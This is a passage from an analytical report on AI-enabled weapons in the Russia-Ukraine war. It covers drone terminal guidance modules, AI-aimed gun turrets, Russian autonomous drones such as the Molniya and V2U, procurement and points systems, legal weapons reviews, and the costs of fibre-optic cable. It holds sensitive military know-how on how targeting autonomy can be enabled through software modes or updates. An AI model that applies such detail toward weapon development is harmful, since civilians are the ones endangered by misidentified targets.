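Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, and frequent software updates could add many of these weapons reviews. At least 200 Ukrainian companies are working on military AI, according to Euromaidan Press. If each released one update a month, reviewers would face 2,400 versions a year, or about ten every working day. If three people spent two weeks on each version, the reviews would require about 330 full-time staff. If only one update in ten changed how software recognises or follows a target, and reviewers looked only at those, about 33 people would be enough. These assumptions are only illustrative, but the number of staff needed depends heavily on how well the updates are sorted. The estimate also leaves out software written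 in brigade workshops, which a reviewer in Kyiv might not know about.

### Money, organisation or points

The American political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory offers one explanation of why only some units adopt these systems. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations stay with rich adopters, and those that require new habits favour young organisations, which have fewer old habits to give up. The theory concerns states and armed groups, so applying it to brigades stretches it somewhat.

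The theory explains the general pattern well. Cost prevents few units from adopting guidance modules, since 5 million hryvnias, the smallest monthly allocation Palisa gives for a battalion, would buy more than a thousand at $100 each. Organisation mattered more in 2024, when soldiers gave up on the cheap do-it-yourself kits, which came without training. Training now takes a day or less, and adoption has sped up.

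It is less clear that young units adopt first. Achilles fits the theory, since it grew from an improvised group into a brigade in a few years. But the 58th Brigade, which was flying the TFL-1 by March 2025, is a regular motorised brigade. A proper test would compare every brigade's age, budget and adoption date, most of which should be in the state's purchase records.

The other explanation is selection: manufacturers offer many products, units keep using the ones that hit, and points give successful units more to spend. If 20 of a crew's 100 drones each kill one soldier, its unit earns about 120 points. With a module that doubles the hit rate, the unit earns about 240 from the same number of drones, before counting the extra points for strikes with guided drones.

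Points cannot have started the spread of autonomy, because the state began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 and the 58th Brigade was flying the TFL-1 five months before Brave1 Market accepted points. Vernon argues in *Fighting for Survival* that the great variety of Ukrainian drones would probably be impossible without the marketplace, but much of that variety came earlier. When DOT-Chain opened in July 2025, more than 80 manufacturers had already offered over 400 types. Points also cover a limited share of the supply. The roughly 500,000 items units ordered in the first year equal about a sixth of the FPV drones the military received in 2025, and production has more than doubled since.

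The indirect influence of these orders may be larger. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence uses data from them, together with battlefield records, to decide what to buy centrally, according to its *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. A product that does well with a few hundred units can then be supplied to the rest of the military.

Battlefield results probably determine which products survive, while money and training determine how fast units adopt them. The points system makes battlefield results matter more, but it rewards only part of what a good weapon should do. A pilot who holds off because a civilian is too close earns no points for doing so. If a targeting module sometimes jumps to the wrong truck, the only penalty is the points the unit would have earned from the hits it missed, so a manufacturer that spent money preventing such errors would recover little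 of it through the system.

### The pull back towards the centre

The marketplaces have grown quickly, but units still choose a much smaller share of drones than officials had planned. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian Official* reports that in late 2025 the head of the procurement agency expected units to choose 70% of FPV drones through DOT-Chain within a year. By October 2026, only 20% of the drones the agency had bought since DOT-Chain's launch had gone through it, according to Ukrinform's *DOT-Chain Defence забезпечує постачання 20% безпілотників від Агенції оборонних закупівель* (2026). The comparison is rough because the 20% covers all types of drone and includes the slow first months, but the gap is large.

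The ministry also merged its purchasing bodies into one agency in January 2026, Janes (2026) reports, and it is now moving to tenders in which the lowest price is the main criterion, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026). These tenders could slow the spread of terminal guidance. The TFL-1 adds about a tenth to the price of a Vyriy-10, so the version without guidance would win a tender decided on price alone. To get guidance, officials would have to require it in the specification, where they could also set limits on it, such as a maximum lock-on distance. A named official in the ministry would then have made the decision to acquire autonomy, whereas no official there makes it when a manufacturer adds a module to a drone that crews already receive.

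Command is also becoming more centralized. The Unmanned Systems Forces, commanded by Robert Brovdi, now lead a group of the most effective drone units, including the 414th and 20th Brigades. These units still choose their own equipment on DOT-Chain, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Units participating in the Drone Line initiative*. But a single commander could set one rule for when all these units' pilots may lock on, and discipline those who ignored it.

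Shared software gives the state another way to oversee these drones. CSIS found that the military increasingly requires drones to connect to common systems such as Delta, which shows commanders a live map of the battlefield and records hits. The state has also begun to codify guidance modules as separate components. Reviewers could check a module once and approve it for every drone that carries it, as long as they checked it again when its software changed.

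Rules on human control are still hard to enforce for uncodified drones, donated drones and workshop software. The ministry could order units to register any targeting software they install, and Brave1 could refuse points for strikes made with unregistered versions. This would give brigades that value the points a reason to comply, but they could still fly drones with unregistered software. If those drones hit more often, some commanders might accept losing the points.

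## Ukrainian weapons that can pick their own targets

By December 2026, Ukrainian units had weapons whose software could find, recognise and follow a target. But in the strikes reporters have described in detail, a person still picked the target. Area search, in which no person picks the target, remains poorly documented. The table covers five systems that come close to area search or supply part of it.

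| System | What the software does | What the person does | Known users | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee attack drone | Steers the final dive | Picks the target and hands over the steering | 13th Khartiia Brigade | Reporter's visits to the front |
| Hornet long-range attack drone | Steers when jamming cuts the link | Flies it by camera; role under heavy jamming unclear | 1st Azov Corps | A newsletter and press reports |
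| Khyzhak gun turret | Detects and tracks drones | Presses a button to confirm the shot | More than 10 units | Ministry and developer |
| Sky Sentinel gun turret | Detects, tracks and aims at drones | Unclear whether anyone approves each shot | Air defence around Kyiv | Air Force and a US Army paper |
| TerMIT ground robot with AI KIT | Finds a passable route | Runs the mission | Achilles Brigade | Manufacturer |

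### The Bumblebee

The Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a strike near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had picked up signs that a Russian drone team had moved into some abandoned warehouses. One pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but jamming stopped both. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, who had a Bumblebee, were given the third attempt.

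With the drone high above the village, they pointed one of its cameras at the eastern side of a building. Bober checked the picture against a digital map and agreed that it was the right building. Lipa locked on and flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself. It lost contact with the crew on the way down but kept correcting its speed and heading, and exploded against an outer wall. Another drone filmed the impact, but it was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

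This was terminal guidance, with the work divided as it was with the TFL-1. People looking at another drone's pictures concluded that soldiers were behind a wall, and the software kept this drone aimed at the wall.

The Bumblebee is the best documented of the five systems, because the reporter spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units. The evidence for the figures about it is weaker. A manufacturer's pamphlet is the source for the count of more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, although pilots said they had flown thousands more since. DroneXL (2026), summarising the newspaper's investigation, gives a hit rate of over 70% for Schmidt's drones.

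A captain who brings new technology into the Khartiia Brigade and other technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. That seems to conflict with the 70% figure, which is well above the success rate CSIS found for even the most skilled pilots without guidance. Both could be true if the captain was referring to flights without jamming, in which a good pilot keeps control until impact.

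### The Hornet

The Hornet is a catapult-launched polystyrene aircraft with a two-metre wingspan. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives it a range of more than 100 kilometres, a payload of 4.5 kilograms and a price of $6,000. UNITED24 Media, a news site affiliated with the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, repeats similar figures from the German newspaper BILD, which cited an unnamed source. Perennial Autonomy, another of Schmidt's companies, makes the Hornet. In July 2025 the company, then called Swift Beat, agreed to supply drones to Ukraine.

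The Hornet is a middle-strike drone, a class that hits supply routes and depots tens of kilometres behind the front. President Zelensky said in May 2026 that the number of strikes beyond 20 kilometres had quadrupled. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance became common on FPV drones in 2025 and reached middle-strike drones in 2026. Ukraine builds tens of thousands of these larger drones a year. According to a May 2026 post in Axe's newsletter, Trench Art, the 1st Azov Corps was flying Hornets against trucks and vans on the roads towards Pokrovsk, which Russian troops had covered with jamming.

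These accounts do not make clear whether a person or the drone picks the truck. A pilot flies the Hornet using its two cameras. If the video lasts long enough for the pilot to mark a vehicle, the Hornet does roughly what a drone with a TFL-1 does, but much farther away. If jamming covers the whole road, the pilot may have no video in which to mark a vehicle. In that case, the crew could choose a stretch of road before launch and let the drone pick the vehicle, which would be area search.

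Axe calls the drones autonomous, but he describes the AI as terminal guidance that takes over when the operator loses contact, which suggests that someone has already chosen the target. The difference would matter more for a Hornet than for an FPV drone, because a Hornet could fly alone for longer. At its strike speed of 200 kilometres an hour, it would take six minutes to cover 20 kilometres without a link.

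### Turrets that shoot at drones

In May 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced a compact gun turret for use near the front (*Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret*). The turret detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its flight path. The operator "only needs to confirm the strike with a single press of a button", Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine tests AI-powered turret meant to counter fibre-optic drones at front line* (2026). The 20th Unmanned Systems Brigade was the first to use it. UNITED24 Media calls the turret the Khyzhak and says it targets FPV drones, larger attack drones and fibre-optic drones, which have no radio link to jam.

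These three reports rely on statements from the ministry, Brave1 or the developer, so they amount to one source. They are fairly good evidence that units have the turret and that it has a confirmation button, but poor evidence of how well it shoots or whether crews always press the button before it fires.

The button also gives the operator little time to think. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in nine seconds. In that time, an operator can check whether a friendly drone is due to fly past, but probably not much else.

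Sky Sentinel is a heavier turret that protects cities. It combines a heavy machine gun with commercial sensors and AI software and costs $150,000, according to *Sky Sentinel* (Serowik, 2026), a paper by a US Army colonel. Its range is short and bad weather hampers it. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that on 4 October 2026 Zelensky announced that twelve AI-aimed turrets were in place, including around Kyiv, and that the next day the Air Force said the turrets had shot down their first jet-powered drones.

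Serowik writes that Sky Sentinel can detect, track and engage aerial threats autonomously. The Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that AI had eliminated human error and made it possible to target jet drones. Neither statement makes clear whether a soldier approves each shot. If no one does, Sky Sentinel is the clearest Ukrainian example of a weapon that picks its own targets.

Private donors paid for the turrets around Kyiv through UNITED24 (2026), the government's fundraising platform, which planned to add eight more. These turrets came through a government body that announced their deployment, unlike drones that donors give straight to a brigade. Expensive turrets in fixed positions are also much easier to count and inspect than single-use explosive drones that cost a few hundred dollars.

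### A robot that finds its own way

Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it wants machines that need fewer of them. Livingstone (2026) reports in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that front-line units often have only 50 to 60% of their authorised strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. Ground robots already carry supplies to such positions and bring back the wounded.

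In late August 2026, the Achilles Brigade sent out TerMIT ground robots with a navigation module called AI KIT. The route took 17 hours, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off-road, the module looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles, assesses whether the robot can get through, and follows preset instructions if it can't. It needs to determine only how big an obstacle is and whether it blocks the way, not what the obstacle is.

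This account comes from the manufacturer, TENCORE, which calls the mission the world's first with AI-controlled ground vehicles. TENCORE also says it is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, so the August mission probably relied on at least one of the three.

AI KIT chooses a route but has no part in choosing targets. It matters here because armed versions of the TerMIT exist. A brigade that combined self-driving with a turret's detection software would have many of the parts of a ground weapon that searches an area. There seems to be no public report of anyone doing this.

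### What changed after June 2025

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. Drones could follow a target but needed people to tell one target from another. One Ukrainian manufacturer said the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

The institute also recorded a claim about a more advanced system, the GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two FPV drones. In late May 2025, the Ukrainian start-up that owns the system reported its first autonomous missions. Fedorov said that a mothership drone of this kind could find, identify and strike targets by itself up to 300 kilometres away. The institute judged the GOGOL-M's real effectiveness and autonomy unclear because it was still being tested on the battlefield.

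Since then, lock-on has become much more common. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a guidance module called Underdog, which works much like the TFL-1. It had supplied more than 50,000 of them to front-line units by the end of 2025, according to The New York Times. Ukraine says that strikes using AI increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times article. That figure doesn't show how many of these strikes used AI to pick the target and how many used it only to steer.

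Progress on area search is harder to establish. Euromaidan Press interviewed more than a dozen developers, manufacturers, military insiders and analysts, and concluded in April 2026 that no weapon yet navigated, detected, selected and struck a target without a pilot. But Walrus, the National Guard developer, said in the same article that both sides already had this capability and seldom used it. He expected wider use within 18 months (by October 2027). Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said that automatic decision-making was "still missing".

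These views differ less than they seem to. Walrus may have meant that developers have built such systems and made them work in trials, while Stepanenko was describing what she could observe in the fighting. The systems are probably not yet reliable enough for combat. Jack, the other National Guard programmer, said that nobody had cleanly solved reliability and identification, and that software detects targets much less reliably when they take up only a few pixels of the picture.

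This also helps explain why lock-on spread first. A pilot who marks a distant truck already knows what it is, perhaps because a reconnaissance team reported it, so the software only has to track it. A drone searching alone has to recognise the truck from the same small, blurry image. CSIS reports that software recognises targets from an average of one kilometre away in combat and up to two in optimal conditions. That is much farther than the manufacturer described in 2025, but such software still fell short of human pilots in the battlefield tests that Euromaidan Press reported.

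Later reports describe slightly more autonomy. In September 2026, InternetUA reported on drones that recognise dozens of types of military object. An operator sets parameters before launch, and the system then helps find and classify targets. This resembles area search, but a person may still make the final choice, since InternetUA says only that the system "helps". The same day, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

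The headline of Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (October 2026) means "Found it, hit it. Now without an operator". The soldier quoted beneath it says that you may not even see the target, but the AI sees it from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square. The description fits a pilot who approves what the software has found better than a drone that attacks on its own, because a square on a screen is useful only if someone is watching. Such marking would still be a real advance on a pilot finding the target unaided. RBC-Ukraine reported in the same month that AI could take over battlefield decisions within months, so it treated this change as still to come.

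Some Ukrainian drones have probably found and struck targets by themselves, in trials and perhaps on a few combat missions. There is no good public evidence that any unit does this routinely against soldiers or vehicles. Convincing evidence would be a named unit's account, backed by the drone's records, of a mission in which the crew set only an area and a type of target. Ukraine has reasons not to publish one, since it would help Russia and invite legal questions, so the lack of such an account is only weak evidence that no such mission has happened.

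### Shooting at drones and shooting at trucks

A turret that chose its own targets among drones would still be much less dangerous to civilians than a drone that chose among vehicles, because an FPV drone has nobody on board. If the turret shot down a Ukrainian drone by mistake, the army would lose a few hundred dollars and perhaps a mission. A drone that targeted soldiers would also have to recognise those who are wounded or trying to surrender, because the law of war protects them.

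Civilians drive trucks and vans too, so the danger to them from a drone that attacks vehicles depends heavily on where it searches. Suppose its software correctly marks 80% of military trucks as targets and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones. The table shows the results if it scans 1,000 trucks on each of two roads.

| | Supply road near the front | Ordinary road |
|---|---|---|
| Military trucks | 900 | 100 |
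| Civilian trucks | 100 | 900 |
| Military trucks marked as targets | 720 | 80 |
| Civilian trucks marked as targets | 5 | 45 |
| Civilian share of marked trucks | Under 1% | 36% |

The software has the same error rates on both roads. On the first it makes an occasional mistake, while on the second more than a third of the trucks it would attack are civilian. These error rates are invented, but the effect is general, so a test score is of little use for judging the danger to civilians unless the traffic is also known. Whoever launches the drone has to know who uses the road that day, and that knowledge goes out of date as the drone flies. The problem is more serious for the Hornet than for an FPV drone because the Hornet attacks roads in occupied territory where people still live.

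Turrets endanger people on the ground because bullets that miss fall back to earth. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer in the Air Force, said in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the turrets destroy jet drones on their final approach, which around Kyiv may be over houses. The worst mistake would be to fire at an aircraft with people in it. But a turret stays where soldiers put it, so they can work out in advance which directions are safe to fire in and when friendly aircraft are due. Holding fire is also dangerous, because the attacking drone is carrying explosives towards the city.

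This comparison depends on the turret firing only at things in the air. Its camera and machine gun can also point at a road. If software alone keeps the turret from targeting people, someone could remove that limit by changing the software.

### A setting the crew can change

Recognition software typically draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each one a label and a score. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press the scores for Russian combat vehicles. The scores were low for distant vehicles and reached 90% for some in the foreground. With lock-on, the pilot picks one of the boxes, while in area search the program selects and attacks an object with the right label and a high enough score. Both modes can use the same camera, small computer and steering.

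To search an area for targets, a drone needs further software to reach it without a pilot, search in a sensible pattern, and do something safe if it finds nothing. Adding this to a cheap FPV drone that can only follow a marked target would take a lot of work, but a drone that already navigates by itself and recognises vehicles may need little more than an update. Transformer notes that people often remain involved in attacks because of hardware limits, but sometimes "just as a software choice".

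Software updates have already extended the distance drones can fly without a pilot. Early Underdog modules could steer a drone over its last 400 metres, and the fifth version of the software raised this to 2,000, according to The New York Times. At 80 kilometres an hour, that increases the time between lock-on and impact from 18 seconds to 90. Someone inspecting the drone from the outside might not notice the change.

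X-Drone, another Ukrainian company, has gone further by training software to find a stationary target, such as an oil-storage tank, and hit it without a pilot. If a commander has chosen a particular depot and the drone only picks the tank, a person has still made the main decision. The same software would be doing area search, with no change to its code, if the crew set it to look for any storage tank in a whole district.

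So the decision to acquire area search can be entirely separate from the decision to switch it on. A ministry might approve a drone for lock-on, the manufacturer might add a search mode in an update, and a crew might select that mode when jamming is heavy. Encryption makes it hard for a brigade's technicians to edit a company's software, but it doesn't stop a crew from using a mode the company has included. The New York Times adds that talented programmers could copy and modify many of the cheaper systems.

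Inspectors could not reliably tell from a drone's hardware which mode its crew had used. Russian specialists who took apart a damaged Bumblebee could describe its chips and circuit board, but those parts would look the same in any mode. Software or records that survive a crash may reveal more. Ukrainian investigators examined a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 and believe they can prove that AI chose its final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

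The state could make such checks easier by requiring every guidance module to record which mode it was in, which object the pilot marked and when. Most of the drones explode, so the module would have to send this record back before the link failed. The state could also require manufacturers to supply area search only as a separate version that needs its own approval.

A turret connected to its operator by cable allows a stronger safeguard. The manufacturer can run the firing circuit through the operator's button, so that no software update can make the gun fire by itself. An inspector could check the wiring in a few minutes. A similar switch on a drone could keep the explosive from arming until the pilot sent a command. But the pilot would have to send it before jamming cut the link, and an armed drone in search mode could still choose any truck on the road.

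## Russia's fibre-optic drones and its autonomous ones

Russia's experience is a good test of the argument that armies must let software finish an attack when jamming cuts a drone's link near the target. Russian front-line units faced the same problem as Ukraine's and dealt with it mainly by using fibre-optic cable, which leaves the pilot in control. Russia has also built drones that reportedly choose targets themselves, but some of these are long-range weapons that small units do not launch.

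### Control through a cable

A glass fibre that looks like fishing line carries the pilot's commands to a fibre-optic drone and high-resolution video back (Forces News, 2026). Radio jammers don't affect the light inside the fibre, and hills between the pilot and the drone don't block it. The Kyiv Independent (2025) observed that the picture in strike footage now stays perfect as a result.

The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can turn it away almost until impact, even under heavy jamming. The drone would therefore satisfy a rule that required this ability, unlike one with the TFL-1. This control doesn't guarantee that pilots will show restraint, since Russian pilots in Kherson have attacked civilians they could see clearly.

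The spool that holds the fibre weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), so the drone can carry less weight in explosives or batteries. The spool also changes the drone's balance, so manufacturers had to adapt their designs. The pilot has to avoid sharp turns and loops around trees, because the fibre can snag or snap. Most Ukrainian units fly these drones 15 to 25 kilometres, and the longest spools hold about 50 kilometres of fibre.

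The quality of the spools also varies. One kink or uneven layer of fibre can ruin a spool, and most Ukrainian winding machines are homemade. A crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit's vehicle had made three or four trips under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective.

The cable also makes ambushes easier, because a radio-controlled drone on the ground would often lose its signal. Russian crews land fibre-optic drones beside supply roads and leave them there until a vehicle approaches, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign*. The waiting drone works a little like a mine, except that a pilot can look at each vehicle before attacking.

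### From Kursk to the rest of the front

The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian developers worked on fibre-optic cables and target-tracking software at the same time, probably so that they wouldn't have to wait for the software to mature. The cables were ready first, and from mid-2024 fibre-optic drones let Russian forces carry out precise strikes that Ukrainian jammers couldn't stop.

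Russia's fibre-optic drones had their first big success in Kursk, the Russian border region that Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024. The drones helped to make the Ukrainian position there unsustainable, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia in Kursk and withdrew in March 2025. A disproportionate share of Russian bloggers' strike videos came from Kursk, which suggests that Russia concentrated these scarce drones where they mattered most.

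Russia was making more than 50,000 fibre-optic drones a month by September 2025, after doubling production that year. The figure comes from Alexey Chadayev, head of a Russian drone developer, in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* (2025). He had an interest in giving a high number, but Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had also conceded that Russia was ahead.

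Most Russian FPV drones still used radio that summer. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes a plan by Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army that allotted 560 drones a day, 111 of them (20%) fibre-optic. By May 2026, a Ukrainian drone operator put the share at 90% in his part of the Kharkiv region, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). The two figures cover different sectors, so they are better evidence that the share rose than of how much it rose.

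Ukraine followed about a year later. Its procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, about an eighth of all the FPV drones the military received. It then delivered more than 92% as many in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026). That is roughly three times the 2025 monthly rate.

Many units didn't wait for the agency. An officer in the Khartiia Brigade told Ukrainska Pravda that direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand. The rest came through the two marketplaces, unit budgets and soldiers' own money. The decentralised system that spread guidance modules therefore also spread fibre-optic drones, which keep a person in control.

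### Was cable better than AI?

In the summer of 2025, Vitaliy Goncharuk, who runs the company A19Lab and used to chair Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre optics had proved "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. His background is in AI, so he had no obvious reason to favour fibre optics. The Institute for the Study of War also found that both armies had struggled with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025 and had turned to fibre.

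That judgement was probably right at the time. Goncharuk also expected AI to have little effect on the battlefield for Ukraine, which now looks wrong. A substantial share of Ukraine's drones now have guidance modules, and newer modules can lock on from much farther away. Cable improved over the same period. The Kharkiv operator said Russian spools had grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50.

Published hit rates don't settle whether fibre-optic or autonomous drones are better now. The Moscow Times' article on fibre-optic drones, *A revolution in drone warfare* (2026), quotes an estimate that Ukrainian drones hit their targets 80% of the time and Russian ones 25%. The 80% figure matches the one Azhnyuk gave for a brigade using his company's products. Nobody measured either figure under controlled conditions, and if the gap between the two armies is real, the quality of the drones and crews may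 matter more than the choice between cable and software.

A fibre-optic cable protects a drone from jamming for the whole flight, while terminal guidance helps only once the pilot has flown the drone to the area and marked a target. But a drone without a spool can carry more explosive and follow a car around a corner without the risk of breaking a cable.

### Russian drones that steer or choose

Russia kept working on autonomous drones while it scaled up its fibre-optic ones. The table separates the main systems by what their software reportedly does and who launches them.

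| Weapon | What the software does | Who launches it |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | Follows a target the operator has marked | Crews in front-line armies |
| V2U | Finds and selects targets | Not publicly known |
| Molniya without an antenna | Picks an object at a site chosen before launch | Not publicly known |
| Koshchei | Avoids obstacles; role in targeting unclear | Front-line forces |
| Jet-powered drones used against Kyiv | Navigates and probably selects targets | Long-range forces under central command |

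The Lancet, a winged attack drone, has been able to lock on to targets since 2023. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in footage published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The same kind of error could send a drone into a farmer's truck.

The V2U appears to be the unnamed drone that the institute described in June 2025. It navigated by comparing the ground with stored images, then detected and selected a target without an operator's approval. It carried a three-kilogram warhead up to 80 kilometres. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six with differently coloured wings so that the drones could recognise each other. If this description is accurate, Russia was testing area search in combat by May 2025. But the description relies heavily on the observations of a Ukrainian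 electronic-warfare expert, and the drones launched were few compared with the 560 a day in a single army's plan.

Better evidence comes from the Molniya, a cheap winged drone that Russian crews normally steer using its camera. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing a new version in the Zaporizhzhia region since May 2026, and that this version chooses its own targets. On 3 July, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that ordinary drone detectors might miss it. Three days later, one exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people.

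Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times about a Russian drone. They said it had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and that none of the half-dozen drones in its group was transmitting. The drone's small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, so they could read its terrain images and target-recognition code. This is much stronger evidence of autonomy than a drone's behaviour in the air, but it comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that the newspaper's reporters photographed came from other drones.

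A person had chosen the petrol station, although headlines called the drone fully autonomous. The software was meant to find a propane tank there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Under the American directive, the tanks at one particular station might count as a specific target group that an operator had selected, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore bad steering, and better target recognition would not have prevented them.

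Removing the antenna also changes the crew's role. A pilot with a TFL-1 decides during the flight whether to hand over the steering, but launching a Molniya without an antenna turns on its autonomy, and the crew can't turn it off. No public account identifies the unit that launched the drones at Zaporizhzhia. If ordinary Molniya crews did, small Russian units already have a weapon that makes the final choice of target. If a special test team did, the launches are weaker evidence that small units have such a weapon.

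Much less is known about the Koshchei. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites Ukrainian reports from October that Russian forces had begun using it at the front. She describes a fast, manoeuvrable reconnaissance drone with AI, cameras and obstacle avoidance. These features do not mean that it chooses targets, but obstacle avoidance could help an attack drone get around a building like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

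### The drones over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs with 29 jet-powered drones, killing nine people and injuring 47, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, said one jamming system had blocked the drones' satellite navigation and another had blocked their radio control. He said the drones were therefore relying on their own guidance and hitting more or less anywhere in the city. The damaged buildings included four apartment blocks, the opera house and the German embassy.

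The scattered pattern fits his explanation, but it would also fit drones that had lost their way or a deliberate attempt to hit the city at random. In her brief for that week, Kryzhanivska also reports that the drones used autonomous guidance, and quotes an analyst who thinks Russia is using Ukrainian cities to test and calibrate it. Guidance systems of this kind can run on a computer that costs about $100.

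A drone that loses satellite navigation can still reach a target its operators chose. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) describes a Russian module called Susanin that compares camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. It can guide a drone to a building whose location its operators entered before launch. The drone needs to choose its own target only if the target moves or nobody knows exactly where it is.

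Jamming still creates a greater need for autonomy in long-range weapons than in FPV drones, because fibre-optic cables cannot span hundreds of kilometres. But large factories build these weapons and senior commanders order the attacks, so a rule for drone crews would not affect them. Autonomous technology can reach the front more easily than the long-range weapons themselves. Molfar and AIN report that Russia has put Susanin on the Molniya as well as on its long-range Geran drones.

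### Central control in the Russian army

Volunteers pioneered much of Russia's work on drones and AI, as they did in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War reports that the Kremlin has since tried to control them by limiting their visits to the front and their crowdfunding. The Kremlin also reportedly put 243 billion roubles, about $3 billion, into 407 aircraft companies in 2023 and 2024. State involvement didn't always help. A defence ministry centre at a volunteer battalion's base in occupied Donetsk reportedly produced cheap drones that Ukrainian jammers could stop.

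Rubicon, an elite drone organisation under Russia's defence ministry, is better equipped and trained than ordinary units. In the summer of 2025, the Center Group of Forces, which commands several armies, divided the area beyond the front into sectors and assigned drone units to each. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Rubicon detachments received 14 of the 22 sectors more than 10 kilometres past the front line, and special forces brigades the other eight. The Center Group also capped its use of FPV drones at 4,000 a day. It had about 1,700 crews by the autumn, so the cap would have allowed each crew an average of two or three drones a day.

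A Ukrainian brigade can choose some of its own drones, while these Russian crews depended much more on what their superiors allotted. The contrast is limited because Russian armies divided up their sectors differently, some naval infantry units stayed outside the Center Group's scheme, and Ukraine has put some of its best drone units under one commander. Dowling writes in *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* that Russia is now trying to expand its elite units through a centralised command.

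Russian commanders can limit autonomy simply by issuing more fibre-optic drones, which keep pilots in control of attacks, or extend it by issuing Molniyas without antennas, which pilots can't control. There seems to be no public evidence that they have restricted autonomy this way. The V2U tests and the attacks on Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv look more like organised programmes than the work of brigade workshops. Ukraine's most autonomous weapons may also come from higher levels of command. Meduza cites Fedorov, who has since left the defence ministry, as saying that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets in occupied Crimea.

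Central control makes it easier to establish who chose an autonomous weapon, but it limits such choices only if leaders want it to.

### The price of keeping a pilot in control

Fibre-optic cable was cheap when Russia adopted it. UNITED24 Media's *A year after Ukrainian drone strikes, Russia’s only fiber-optic factory* reports that the price of fibre in China rose from 16 to 40 yuan a kilometre (about $2.30 to $5.80) during 2025, and that suppliers have raised prices by 2.5 to 4 times since the start of 2026. The last column of the table assumes a fourfold rise on top of the higher 2025 price.

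| Length of cable | At $2.30 per km | At $5.80 per km | At $23.20 per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | $23 | $58 | $232 |
| 20 km | $46 | $116 | $464 |
| 50 km | $115 | $290 | $1,160 |

These figures exclude the spool and the converter that connects it to the drone, though the drone no longer needs a radio. At the lowest fibre price, $100 buys either a guidance module or 43 kilometres of fibre, so fibre was the cheaper remedy on most flights. At the highest price, $100 buys only four kilometres, and 20 kilometres costs more than a basic Vyriy-10.

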